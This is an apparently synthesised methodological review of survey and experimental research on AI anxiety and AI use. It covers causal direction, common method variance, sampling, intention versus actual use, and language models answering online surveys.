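A correlation between anxiety and AI use doesn't show which one affects the other. If they correlate at −0.30, the path coefficient between them is −0.30 whichever way the arrow points. A more complicated diagram doesn't solve the problem. If a survey found that anxiety correlated at −0.50 with confidence in using AI, and confidence correlated at 0.40 with use, three different diagrams could explain these numbers. All three would predict the same correlation between anxiety and use (−0.50 × 0.40 = −0.20).

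| Diagram | Predicted correlation between anxiety and use | Effect on use of lowering anxiety by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety reduces confidence, and confidence increases use | −0.20 | Rises by 0.20 standard deviations |
| Use increases confidence, and confidence reduces anxiety | −0.20 | None |
| Confidence reduces anxiety and increases use | −0.20 | None |

Statisticians call these models equivalent because they predict the same correlations, so fit indices can't distinguish them. If the real correlation between anxiety and use were −0.45, all three would fit equally badly. But a company that wants more people to use its chatbot should try to reduce their anxiety only if the first diagram is right.

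Indirect effects have the same problem. Researchers often treat them as evidence of a process, especially if the confidence interval excludes zero. For example, Çelik Demirci and colleagues found that anxiety had an indirect effect of −0.21 on trainee teachers' acceptance of generative AI, through lower confidence. Their coefficients imply that confidence and acceptance correlate at about 0.62. If the model is reversed, so that acceptance builds confidence and confidence reduces anxiety, the same data give an indirect effect of about −0.11, with an interval of roughly −0.15 to −0.06. Both intervals exclude zero, so a researcher could have published either model as a finding about how anxiety works.

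Whether people intend to use AI in the future could affect their anxiety today, because intention is a present state of mind and partly reflects past experience. Someone who decided long ago to avoid chatbots may have had no chance to get used to them, or may describe herself as anxious because that explains her decision.

Researchers have modeled the effect in both directions. *Predictors of High School Students' Intentions and Behaviors* treats AI anxiety as an influence on use. Anxiety did not significantly predict students' intention to use AI learning tools (path coefficient 0.056), but more anxious students were less likely to apply what the AI produced (−0.247). The paper interprets this as anxiety keeping students from acting on their intentions, but students who seldom apply AI's answers may equally well stay nervous because they lack practice.

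*Between support and substitution*, a study of students of Spanish in China, treats anxiety as an effect of AI use. Students who used AI as a substitute for their own work had more learning anxiety (a correlation of 0.32) and more career anxiety (0.19), whereas using AI as an aid in class was unrelated to either. Letting AI do the work may make students anxious about how little they are learning, but anxious students may also be more likely to hand their work to AI.

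### What else could link anxiety and use?

A third factor, such as self-efficacy, could affect both anxiety and use, because a person who expects to learn new tools easily has less to fear from AI and more reason to try it. Oksanen, Osma and colleagues collected 20,173 responses from adults in 12 countries for *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*. People were more confident that they could learn to use AI if they had a positive view of it, were younger or used tools such as ChatGPT more often. The link with use fits the idea that confidence leads people to try AI, but practice also builds confidence.

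Personality could also explain the link between anxiety about AI and avoiding it. In the German survey, people with more symptoms of general anxiety tended to be more anxious about AI. If such people also avoid unfamiliar things, anxiety about AI will go with avoiding it, even if the anxiety doesn't cause the avoidance.

A person's job could have the opposite effect. Programmers have many uses for AI and good reason to wonder whether it will replace them, while roofers have fewer uses for it and less reason to worry. Fear of replacement and AI use will therefore tend to rise together across occupations, which could hide the extent to which fear deters people from using AI in a survey of all workers.

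### Do frightening messages make people less willing to use AI?

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning people to groups at random. The groups are then similar on average in confidence, personality and jobs, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researcher did.

The experiment in *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* comes closest to manipulating AI anxiety itself. Its stories about AI controlling humans made readers more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. The increase didn't depend on how easy they found AI to use, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for readers' general view of their own worth and abilities. In a separate survey of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as having more control over humans were more anxious about their jobs.

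The experiment shows that stories can cause anxiety. It doesn't show whether the anxiety made anyone less willing to use AI, because it used perceived usefulness and ease of use to explain who reacted most strongly, not as outcomes.

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarized evidence that AI makes people more productive, another summarized evidence that it replaces workers, and a neutral one gave facts about AI companies. To measure willingness, the researchers then asked managers how likely they were to expand or reduce their team's use of AI and whether they would argue for more of it.

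The video about job losses lowered both scores by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. This is a large effect for two minutes of information, especially since more than 70 percent of the managers already viewed AI positively.

The reason for the effect is less clear. Merritt and colleagues estimate that lower perceived benefits and higher perceived risks contributed about equally. But they randomized only the videos, not the beliefs, so this estimate has the same weakness as other estimates of indirect effects. Managers may also have wanted to protect their staff rather than themselves, but the same video lowered the number of staff they planned to employ by 0.2 standard deviations, which fits poorly with that explanation.

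A message about environmental harm had a smaller effect. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans, some of whom first read a short text about AI's effects on the environment. One version warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Another described how AI could save energy in buildings.

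On scales from −100 to +100, the negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but their expected future use of chatbots by only 9 points. The positive text raised opinion of AI's environmental impact by 21 points and left expected use unchanged, though it raised willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points.

The video about productivity also had little effect on average, changing neither the managers' plans nor their willingness to argue for AI. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In surveys, perceived usefulness predicts willingness to use AI much better than perceived risk does. Both findings can be true because surveys compare people who already hold different beliefs, while these experiments tried to change beliefs, and a belief that explains much of the difference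 between people can still be hard to change with a message. Most of the managers already thought AI was useful, so the video gave them little new information.

Warnings about AI don't always make people worry. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. All three versions made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing a job. It seems unlikely that a threat 36 years away would worry people more than one two years away, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. One group can pass the threshold for significance and another just miss it even if their averages hardly differ.

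Stronger warnings can change opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views of AI before and after they read several articles. The 97 who read about catastrophic dangers changed their views substantially. Among the others, describing AI in human terms made little difference. The researchers didn't ask whether participants planned to use AI.

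Together, these results don't show that anxiety causes reluctance. Stories about AI made people anxious and a video about job losses made managers reluctant, but the participants, messages and outcomes all differed. An experiment that measured both anxiety and willingness would still leave some doubt, because a frightening message also gives people information, which they may act on without being afraid. A more convincing experiment would reduce anxiety without telling participants anything about AI's risks or benefits, perhaps with a relaxation exercise, and then record how much they used a chatbot.

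### Does using AI calm people?

Researchers can test whether using AI changes attitudes by randomly assigning people to use it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. All of them did three short tasks, which included improving an email about a dispute at work and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

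People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity and that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think AI products did more good than harm. With groups of this size, each figure could be off by about six points either way. Haslberger and colleagues predicted the opposite before collecting the data, so they can't have shaped the analysis to confirm their expectations.

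But on average, people who used ChatGPT were just as likely as those who worked without it to expect to lose their job to a machine, or to someone better with technology. Among women, though, 13 percent of those who worked without ChatGPT thought they would probably lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 7 percent of those who used it. Among men, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. These percentages represent few people, so the difference between women and men needs confirming in a larger sample.

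The experiment supports the view that using AI improves people's opinions of it, but the result may not apply to very anxious people. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, although 23 percent said they never used it. The researchers chose tasks that showed what ChatGPT could do and asked their questions immediately afterwards. Someone whose first chatbot answer is confidently wrong might react differently. The researchers also didn't ask how tense people felt, so they measured perceived risk and attitude rather than anxiety.

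Outside the laboratory, people who use AI a lot at work worry *more* about their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four rounds of a Gallup survey of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. In most rounds, those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) estimates the gap at about 3 to 12.9 points, depending on the statistical model.

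This seems to contradict Gallup's survey of young people, in which daily users were much less likely than non-users to say AI made them anxious. But a translator who uses a chatbot every day may feel comfortable with it and still expect it to replace her, because she sees how well it translates.

### Following the same people over time

Gallup surveyed many of the same workers repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time, which rules out lasting differences between people, such as personality, as an explanation. When workers thought they might lose their job to technology, they were less engaged at work (by 0.20 standard deviations) and more burnt out (by 0.18) than when they did not. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

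The link between frequent use and worry was also 11.1 points weaker among workers who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing, and this difference held when Makridis followed the same workers over time. This suggests that using AI is not enough by itself to make people fear for their jobs.

Comparing the same people at different times still doesn't show whether using AI leads to worry. If a company announces that it will automate its accounts department, the announcement may cause the accountants to both use AI more and worry more in the same month.

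Researchers can learn more about the order of events if they measure both anxiety and use at least twice. A common method, the cross-lagged panel model, uses two equations:

- Later use = *a* × earlier use + *b* × earlier anxiety
- Later anxiety = *c* × earlier anxiety + *d* × earlier use

*b* and *d* can both be negative at once. If *b* is negative, then among people who used AI equally at the start, the more anxious ones used it less later, which is consistent with fear deterring use. If *d* is negative, then among people who were equally anxious at the start, those who used AI more were less anxious later, which is consistent with use reducing fear.

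This method can also mislead, because confident people might stay calm and take up AI faster than others every year. That would make *b* negative even if anxiety had no effect. With three or more rounds, researchers can reduce this problem by separating lasting differences between people from changes within each person.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tested both directions by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When it measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier. When it used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. So even a long study that tests both directions can reach different answers depending on how it measures the feeling.

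Surveying people several times doesn't help much in showing which came first if each thing is measured only once. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* measured students' dependence on AI in January 2026, their tendency to avoid unpleasant feelings in March and their anxiety symptoms in June. A link between dependence in January and anxiety in June wouldn't show that dependence came first, because the students who depended on AI in January may already have been anxious then. The study also measured general anxiety, not anxiety about AI specifically. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* starts from the opposite assumption, that anxiety about AI leads to dependence on it.

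Longitudinal research is further along on related subjects than on AI anxiety. For instance, Oksanen and colleagues showed that their measure of confidence works the same way over time in Finland, which makes it suitable for tracking change. A comparable study of AI anxiety would also need to record how much people actually used AI.

### Does knowing more about AI make people more willing to use it?

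In a single survey of 154 adults for the master's thesis *The more you know, the less you fear*, Nekrasova (2024) found that people who knew more about AI were less anxious. If people fear AI because they don't understand it, teaching them about it might make them calmer and more willing to use it, but less fear doesn't necessarily lead to more use.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. But when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more.

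Tully and colleagues mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, so people couldn't score high just by claiming to be experts. The table gives the correlations implied by their published statistics for six of their seven studies.

| Sample | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Favourable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
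| 401 people recruited online | Reported use of AI tools over six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a human in 5 tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people recruited online | Favourable views of AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 people recruited online | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The country comparison is the least reliable, despite its large correlation. Its measure of knowledge counts things such as AI-related job titles, so it may reflect the size of a country's AI industry more than what ordinary people know. Controlling for life expectancy, education and income reduced the coefficient by about a third.

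The survey of 1,000 people is the most relevant to anxiety because it included four questions about fear, such as the fear that AI will turn against humans. People who scored lower on the knowledge test were slightly more afraid of AI (a correlation of −0.11 between knowledge and fear) and thought it less capable, but they were also slightly more receptive to it. Fear therefore can't explain their greater receptivity, and controlling for fear and perceived capability made the link between low knowledge and receptivity stronger.

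Tully and colleagues think the explanation is awe. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether a joke is funny may find that ability magical and want to use AI because of it. Some of their evidence comes from indirect effects, which they acknowledge have limits, so they also tested the idea by varying the task. In their seventh study, with 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do tasks that seem to require human qualities such as emotion, but less willing to let it do tasks that don't, such as calculation.

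The reversal fits their theory, but careless answering could produce a similar pattern. People who rush through a survey tend to do badly on a knowledge test, and their other answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want a human for emotional tasks and a machine for calculation, careless people will seem keener than them on using AI for emotional tasks and less keen on using it for calculation. The researchers used attention checks in most of the studies, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The result has held across several samples and two knowledge tests, but the same team ran all of these replications.

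These studies measured what people already knew, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would put them off it. But they suggest that a course could reduce fear without increasing use, especially if part of AI's appeal is that it seems magical. In the British experiment, a short session with ChatGPT improved people's opinion of AI, so a course that includes practice might have a different effect from one that only explains how AI works.

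## How far can questionnaires answer these questions?

Questionnaires are the only practical way to find out how anxious thousands of people are about AI, and they show fairly well which feelings and beliefs go together. They are less good at showing how strongly, because the answers one person gives in one sitting tend to correlate more than the feelings and beliefs themselves do. People's intention to use AI only roughly predicts whether they later use it. Many samples don't resemble the population, and a language model can now fill in an online form convincingly. Even if every answer were accurate, it would still be hard to tell cause from effect.

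### Answers from one person in one sitting

Common method variance is variation in people's answers that comes from how researchers ask rather than what they ask about. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, and others rate everything poorly because they are in a bad mood. People also like to seem consistent, so someone who has just said that AI frightens them may feel they should report little intention to use it. When one of these factors affects two scores, the scores can correlate even if the feelings or beliefs they measure don't.

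The effect can be large. Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, collected 75 data sets from research on the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), each with a correlation between how useful people found a system and how much they used it. The original researchers all measured usefulness with rating scales, such as agree–disagree items, but measured use in several ways.

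| Measure of use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer logs | Recorded time on the system | 0.16 | 3% |
| Open-ended number | Hours of use last week | 0.29 | 8% |
| Frequency scale | From "not at all" to "very often" | 0.42 | 18% |
| Agree–disagree item | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 | 35% |

The correlation was higher the more closely the question about use resembled the questions about usefulness. The type of measure accounted for 56 percent of the variation between studies.

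However, the true correlation may not be 0.16, because at most 12 of the data sets used logs and the studies covered different people and systems. Logs can also miss how much someone relies on a system. A manager may open a reporting tool for only five minutes a week but depend on it for every decision. Still, the other measures kept the same order when Sharma and colleagues left out the studies with logs.

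Willingness to use AI is a state of mind, so computers can't log it. Most studies of AI anxiety therefore correlate answers to one set of agree–disagree items with answers to another, as in the last row of the table.

Some researchers think the problem is much smaller. Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006), in *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, reanalysed 216 correlations from information-systems research and estimated that common method variance inflates them by about 0.10 or less. They used a marker variable, a question with no logical connection to the topic, such as how much the respondent likes the colour blue. If the marker correlates with the other answers, the method is presumably the cause, and researchers can correct for it. For example, if usefulness and use correlate at 0.59 and the marker correlates with both at 0.10, the corrected correlation is (0.59 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.54.

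A marker question, such as how much someone likes blue, can detect a habit of agreeing with everything, but it probably can't detect a wish to be consistent, because people feel no need to make their liking for blue match their opinion of AI. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues make this criticism in *Common Method Bias* (2024), a review that responds partly to *Methodological Threat or Myth?* (2022) by Bozionelos and Simmering, whom they count among the researchers who play down the danger of this bias.

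Podsakoff and colleagues also estimated the size of the effect. They took 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, mostly about people at work, and compared cases where one person supplied both measures with cases where the measures came from different sources. For a negative predictor and a positive outcome, such as anxiety and willingness, the correlation was on average 2.5 times as large when one person supplied both measures as when the measures came from different sources. The ratio was about 1 at the 20th percentile and 3.5 at the 80th.

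If the same average applied to health workers, the pooled correlation between anxiety and intention would shrink from −0.41 to about −0.16, and the variation they share would fall from 17 percent to less than 3 percent. This is only a rough guide, because colleagues are poor judges of each other's feelings and correlations between two people's ratings may therefore be too low.

The habit of agreeing with everything instead shifts correlations in the positive direction. Suppose it accounts for 10 percent of the variation in every score and the rest is accurate. A true correlation of 0.30 between usefulness and intention becomes (0.9 × 0.30) + 0.10 = 0.37. A true correlation of −0.30 between anxiety and intention becomes (0.9 × −0.30) + 0.10 = −0.17. Usefulness then seems to matter about twice as much as anxiety, although the two matter equally. If fear and motivation to learn were unrelated,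 the same habit would produce a correlation of 0.10 between them, not much smaller than some of the positive correlations that researchers have interpreted as facilitating anxiety.

Researchers can reduce these problems through survey design. Waiting three weeks or a month between the questions on anxiety and those on intention weakens correlations noticeably, but waiting an hour does not. In the meta-analyses, for the same combination of negative predictor and positive outcome, measures taken at the same time correlated about 1.2 times as strongly as those taken at different times. Separating the measures in time therefore helps less than using a second source of information.

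The order of the questions also affects how strongly the answers correlate. Podsakoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which two items measuring the same thing correlated at 0.62 when next to each other but only 0.35 when at least six places apart. This may partly explain the high reliability of some AI anxiety scales, especially those with several nearly identical items in a row.

### Why the single-factor test proves little

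Many researchers who study AI acceptance check for common method variance with Harman's single-factor test. They put all the questionnaire items into one factor analysis. If the first factor accounts for less than 50 percent of the variation, they conclude that common method variance has not seriously affected their results.

An invented example shows why this is a mistake. A questionnaire has five scales of four items each, on five unrelated topics. In every item, the topic accounts for half of the variation, a shared habit of answering for 20 percent and chance for the rest. The scales should not correlate, but the habit makes them correlate at about 0.26. The questionnaire still passes easily, because the first factor accounts for only about 32 percent of the variation. A researcher who used ten such scales instead of five would get a better result, with the first factor at only 26 percent,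 but the spurious correlations would be the same.

The test can also give a false positive. In the Bosnian study of the AI Anxiety Questionnaire, the first factor accounted for 50 percent of the variation, but every item was about a fear of AI, so one would expect a strong common factor even if every answer were accurate.

Published results confirm that the test doesn't work. Howard and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,619 sources and found that the first factor accounted for no more of the variation in studies with one source of data than in those with several, and no more in one-time surveys than in repeated ones. It depended instead on things like the number of items. Huynh and Chin reviewed the test's use in information-systems research and found no case in which it had detected common method variance. Podsakoff and colleagues advise against ever using it. Even a test that worked would only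 detect the bias, not remove the inflated correlations from the results.

### How much is in the words themselves?

Two scores can also correlate because their items use words with related meanings. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of TAM they could recover without survey responses. They used latent semantic analysis, which uses a large collection of documents to find words that tend to appear in similar contexts. It gives each word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with related words close together. Adding the positions of an item's words gives the item's position, and researchers can then use these positions to calculate how strongly any two items correlate.

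Gefen and Larsen used about 85,000 articles from the business press and 163,000 from general newspapers, published from 1998 to 2007 and not chosen for any connection with TAM. Yet the items from Davis's original research fell into the expected groups of usefulness, ease of use and intention, after Gefen and Larsen removed a few that fitted more than one group. Usefulness predicted intention much better than ease of use did, as it usually does with human respondents. Together, the two accounted for 53 percent of the variation in intention in both collections.

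The method did less well with the items from a survey about buying books and CDs online. For those items, Gefen and Larsen could compare the articles with people's answers.

| Path | People's answers | Business press | General newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

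The articles reproduced the link between ease of use and usefulness almost exactly, but very little of the link between usefulness and intention. How much of a model comes from language therefore depends on how researchers word the items. The finding that people intend to use AI they consider useful probably reflects more than language, but a high correlation between usefulness and ease of use is weaker evidence about what people think.

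Gefen and Larsen also checked whether people's answers contained information that the articles did not. They fixed the item loadings at the values from the articles and measured how much worse the model fitted the answers. They conclude that it fitted significantly worse for both collections, but their figures support this only for the general newspapers, where misfit (chi-squared) rose from 62.8 to 138.3. For the business press it rose only to 71.1, which could easily be due to chance. The larger increase they report for the business press, 67.2, is the difference between the two article-based models. Loadings from the business press therefore fitted people's answers about as well as loadings estimated from the answers themselves.

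Respondents may still have been doing more than associating words. A relationship can appear in the language because it is true. Journalists also know that people get more out of tools they can operate easily, and their articles reflect it. But a survey that finds the same relationship adds less evidence than it seems to, because anyone who understands the questions might give answers that produce it, even without experience of the technology.

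Later work extends the idea. Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020), in *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language*, applied latent semantic analysis to trust. In several studies of medical AI, trust is among the strongest predictors of willingness to use it. Stanton, Ramnarine-Rieks and Sang (2024), in *Evaluating Item Content and Scale Characteristics Using a Pretrained Neural Network Model*, used a language model to turn items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that researchers can examine the wording while still writing the scale. Researchers could do the same with the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS) to check how far its dimensions come from phrasing.

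### From intention to use

The outcome in each of the structural equation models of AI anxiety compared earlier is what people say they intend, accept or feel attached to, not a record of what they did. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, students' intentions correlated at 0.63 with their use when they reported both at the end of the 14 weeks, but their intentions at the start correlated at only 0.35 with their use at the end. Both figures rely on the students' own reports of how much they used the software.

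If intention only weakly predicts use, a factor that acts only through intention will affect use much less than it affects intention. Among psychology trainees, anxiety had a total effect of −0.20 on the intention to use AI tools. If anxiety affected use only through intention, and intention predicted use at 0.35, the effect on use would be −0.20 × 0.35 = −0.07, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in use.

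*Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* (Turner et al., 2010), a systematic review, found that people's intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with their actual use, but that the model's two central beliefs, perceived usefulness and ease of use, were less likely to. These beliefs therefore seem to predict intended use better than actual use.

The gap between intending to use a technology and actually using it may be wider for AI than for the office software of the 1980s. People can use AI without intending to, because their employer has added it to the email program or a search engine puts an AI summary above the results. Others may intend to use a chatbot but never have a task for it. In both cases, how anxious they feel has little to do with how much they use AI.

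Logs would help, but they also miss some use and some people. A company's records show what an employee does with the company's chatbot, but not with the one on her phone. Researchers also need people's permission to see their logs, and those who worry about privacy are the most likely to refuse, so a study based on logs could lose many of its most anxious participants. Where logs aren't available, Sharma and colleagues recommend asking people for a number, such as their hours of use in the past week, instead of asking whether they agree with a statement about regular use.

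### Who answers

Most studies of the relationship between AI use and AI anxiety recruited students, social-media contacts or members of opt-in panels, who sign up themselves, often for small payments. The best opinion polls instead use probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen.

On some questions, opt-in polls can give very different results from surveys of randomly recruited panels. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent of that age group agreed. Pew attributed much of the gap to people who rush through surveys for the reward and give insincere answers, often by choosing "yes" or "agree".

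To be the whole explanation, respondents who agreed with everything would have to make up about 18 percent of the young people in the opt-in poll. If the same share agreed with everything in a survey where 42 percent of the others agreed that AI made them anxious, the result would rise to 52 percent. The error is proportionally smaller because anxiety about AI is common, but ten points is more than most year-to-year changes in polls about AI.

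A probability sample isn't a perfect cross-section either. Pew recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses and inviting the adult with the next birthday (Park, 2026, *Methodology*). In October 2026, 88 percent of the panel members Pew contacted completed its survey on AI. But the response rate falls to 3 percent when it also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

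A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who take part differ from those who don't. If half the population were anxious about technology, and 2.7 percent of anxious people took part but 3.3 percent of calm people did, only 45 percent of the sample would be anxious. Pollsters give more weight to groups that are under-represented by characteristics such as age and education, but this corrects for a shortage of anxious people only to the extent that anxiety is correlated with those characteristics. Pew interviews some people by telephone (236 of 5,273 in October), which makes it easier for those who avoid computers to take part.

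Samples of students and AI users also tend to leave out the people with the strongest fears. If the spread of anxiety in a sample is half as wide as in the population, a correlation of −0.40 between anxiety and willingness to use AI shrinks to about −0.21, even if everyone answers accurately. Anxiety could therefore matter more in the population than studies of chatbot users suggest. Asking everything in one questionnaire has the opposite effect, inflating the correlation, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

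### When a language model fills in the form

Paid survey respondents can now also have a language model answer for them. To test whether researchers would notice, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that answers surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. It kept its answers consistent with an invented person's age, education and politics, so checking for contradictions would not have exposed it either.

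Research on AI anxiety is especially vulnerable to respondents who use AI to answer surveys, because the people most likely to do this are presumably not afraid of AI. Their calm answers are replaced by ones a model generates for an invented person, so the survey could exaggerate or understate anxiety, depending on who that person is.

AI-generated answers might even make the data look better. If newspaper articles contain much of TAM's structure, a model trained on a vast amount of text will have learned that structure, along with the published research on TAM. Its answers would probably give high reliability and the expected paths. Researchers may notice the noise that careless human respondents add, but an AI's answers could appear to support the hypothesis neatly.

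Surveys from 2019 to 2022 were mostly unaffected by this problem. Today, the best protection is to control who receives the questionnaire by recruiting through home addresses, workplaces or classrooms. This prevents one person from posing as hundreds, although a genuine respondent can still paste the questions into a chatbot.

### What "AI" brings to mind

The same questionnaire item about "artificial intelligence" can lead people to rate different things in different years. A respondent in 2019 might have thought of a voice assistant, a factory robot or a film, while one in 2026 is more likely to think of a chatbot she used that morning.

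Average anxiety could change for this reason alone. Suppose everyone rates their fear of humanoid robots at 60 out of 100 and their fear of chatbots at 30. If 80 percent think of robots when they read "AI" and the rest think of chatbots, average fear is 54. If the proportions later reverse, the average falls to 36, although nobody feels differently about either. The same shift could hide a real rise in fear of chatbots.

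Comparisons over time are uncertain even when the question stays the same, because what people mean by AI can change. Pew has asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in the same form since 2021. But ChatGPT, which appeared shortly before concern jumped in 2023, changed what many people meant by AI. The jump may include people who were thinking of a different technology than before, as well as people who had become more worried about the same one.

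The same problem affects comparisons between people. A radiologist and a retired bus driver may both rate their fear of "AI" as 5, though the radiologist is thinking of diagnostic software and the bus driver is thinking of a robot from a film. Tests of measurement invariance can detect some of these differences, but only if the researcher knows which groups to compare. It is simpler for researchers to ask respondents what they were thinking of, or to name a particular tool in the question and say what it would do.

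### Choices about what to analyse and publish

Researchers who study AI anxiety can analyze their data in many ways after collecting them. They can use the total score or one of the four AIAS dimensions, and take intention or attitude as the outcome. They can also control for age and sex or not, and keep or drop people who answered quickly. These choices alone allow 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 analyses. If anxiety had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level would be 87 percent. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5 percent.

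Structural equation models allow even more choices, since researchers can add, remove or reverse arrows until the diagram fits the data. A researcher who removes a non-significant arrow may sincerely think the simpler model is better, but a reader who sees only the final diagram can't tell how many others came before it. The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, as Haslberger and colleagues did for their experiment with ChatGPT.

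Selective publication can exaggerate effects even if each study has only one analysis. Suppose the true correlation between anxiety and intention is −0.10 and many teams each survey 200 people. About 29 percent will get a significant negative result. If journals publish only those results, the published correlations will average about −0.18, and pooling them in a meta-analysis will give an estimate almost twice the true size.

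Older research is somewhat reassuring about publication bias. In Sharma and colleagues' 75 data sets, correlations between usefulness and use were not significantly different in journals than in dissertations and conference papers, which are less selective. But 75 data sets are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and almost everyone expects usefulness to matter. Researchers' expectations about AI anxiety are less settled, and the best meta-analysis of health workers has only three samples, so a few unpublished null results could change its estimate considerably.

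### Types of people instead of averages

Latent class analysis is an alternative to path coefficients, which describe only averages. It assumes the population contains a few types of people, each with a typical pattern of answers, and estimates how common each type is.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, identified four groups among 5,255 American adults based on their answers to nine Pew questions about AI's risks. They named the groups Concerned Pragmatists (42.8 percent), Extreme Alarm (29.1 percent), Moderate Skeptics (17.5 percent) and AI Ambivalent (10.6 percent). A company or government trying to address people's worries might find these groups more useful than a single average.

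However, the groups may not be distinct types. Latent class analysis can produce groups even when concern varies continuously, much as one could sort people into short, medium and tall. The groups with more concern about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads as more serious. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to worldviews that affect how people see many kinds of risk. Part of the pattern could also come from a habit of choosing the more alarming answer to any question. The driving questions work somewhat like a marker variable, an unrelated measure that researchers use to detect such habits.

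Groups would be more convincing evidence of types if one group was high on fear of losing work and low on fear of learning AI, and another was the reverse. A survey that measured both fears and later use could then test whether the first group takes up AI faster. Rafe and colleagues analysed perceived risk and opinions about driving, so their results don't answer that question.

### What a better study would measure

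A better study would use a probability sample that includes people who have never used a chatbot. It would name a specific tool and task, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. It would then ask separately how tense people feel when they use it or imagine using it, how they expect it to affect their jobs, and which harms they think are likely. It would also ask what could go wrong, as Kieslich and colleagues did for legal AI, to find out whether someone who rates a tool as high-risk is thinking of her own data or of other people's jobs.

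The researchers would measure use at least a month later, using logs from participants who agreed to share them and reported hours from everyone else. For people who supplied both, they would compare the two to see how well reported hours can substitute for logs and whether anxious people under-report their use. They would also record whether an employer or teacher required the tool, since people who have to use it may do so every day even if they are very anxious.

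Several survey rounds would show how anxiety and use change together. To test cause and effect, a random half of the sample could do the relaxation exercise suggested earlier. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance, with learning anxiety and job replacement anxiety as separate predictors.

If the correlation between anxiety and later use is only −0.07, as the rough calculation for psychology trainees suggests, researchers would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most of the structural equation studies of AI anxiety had fewer.
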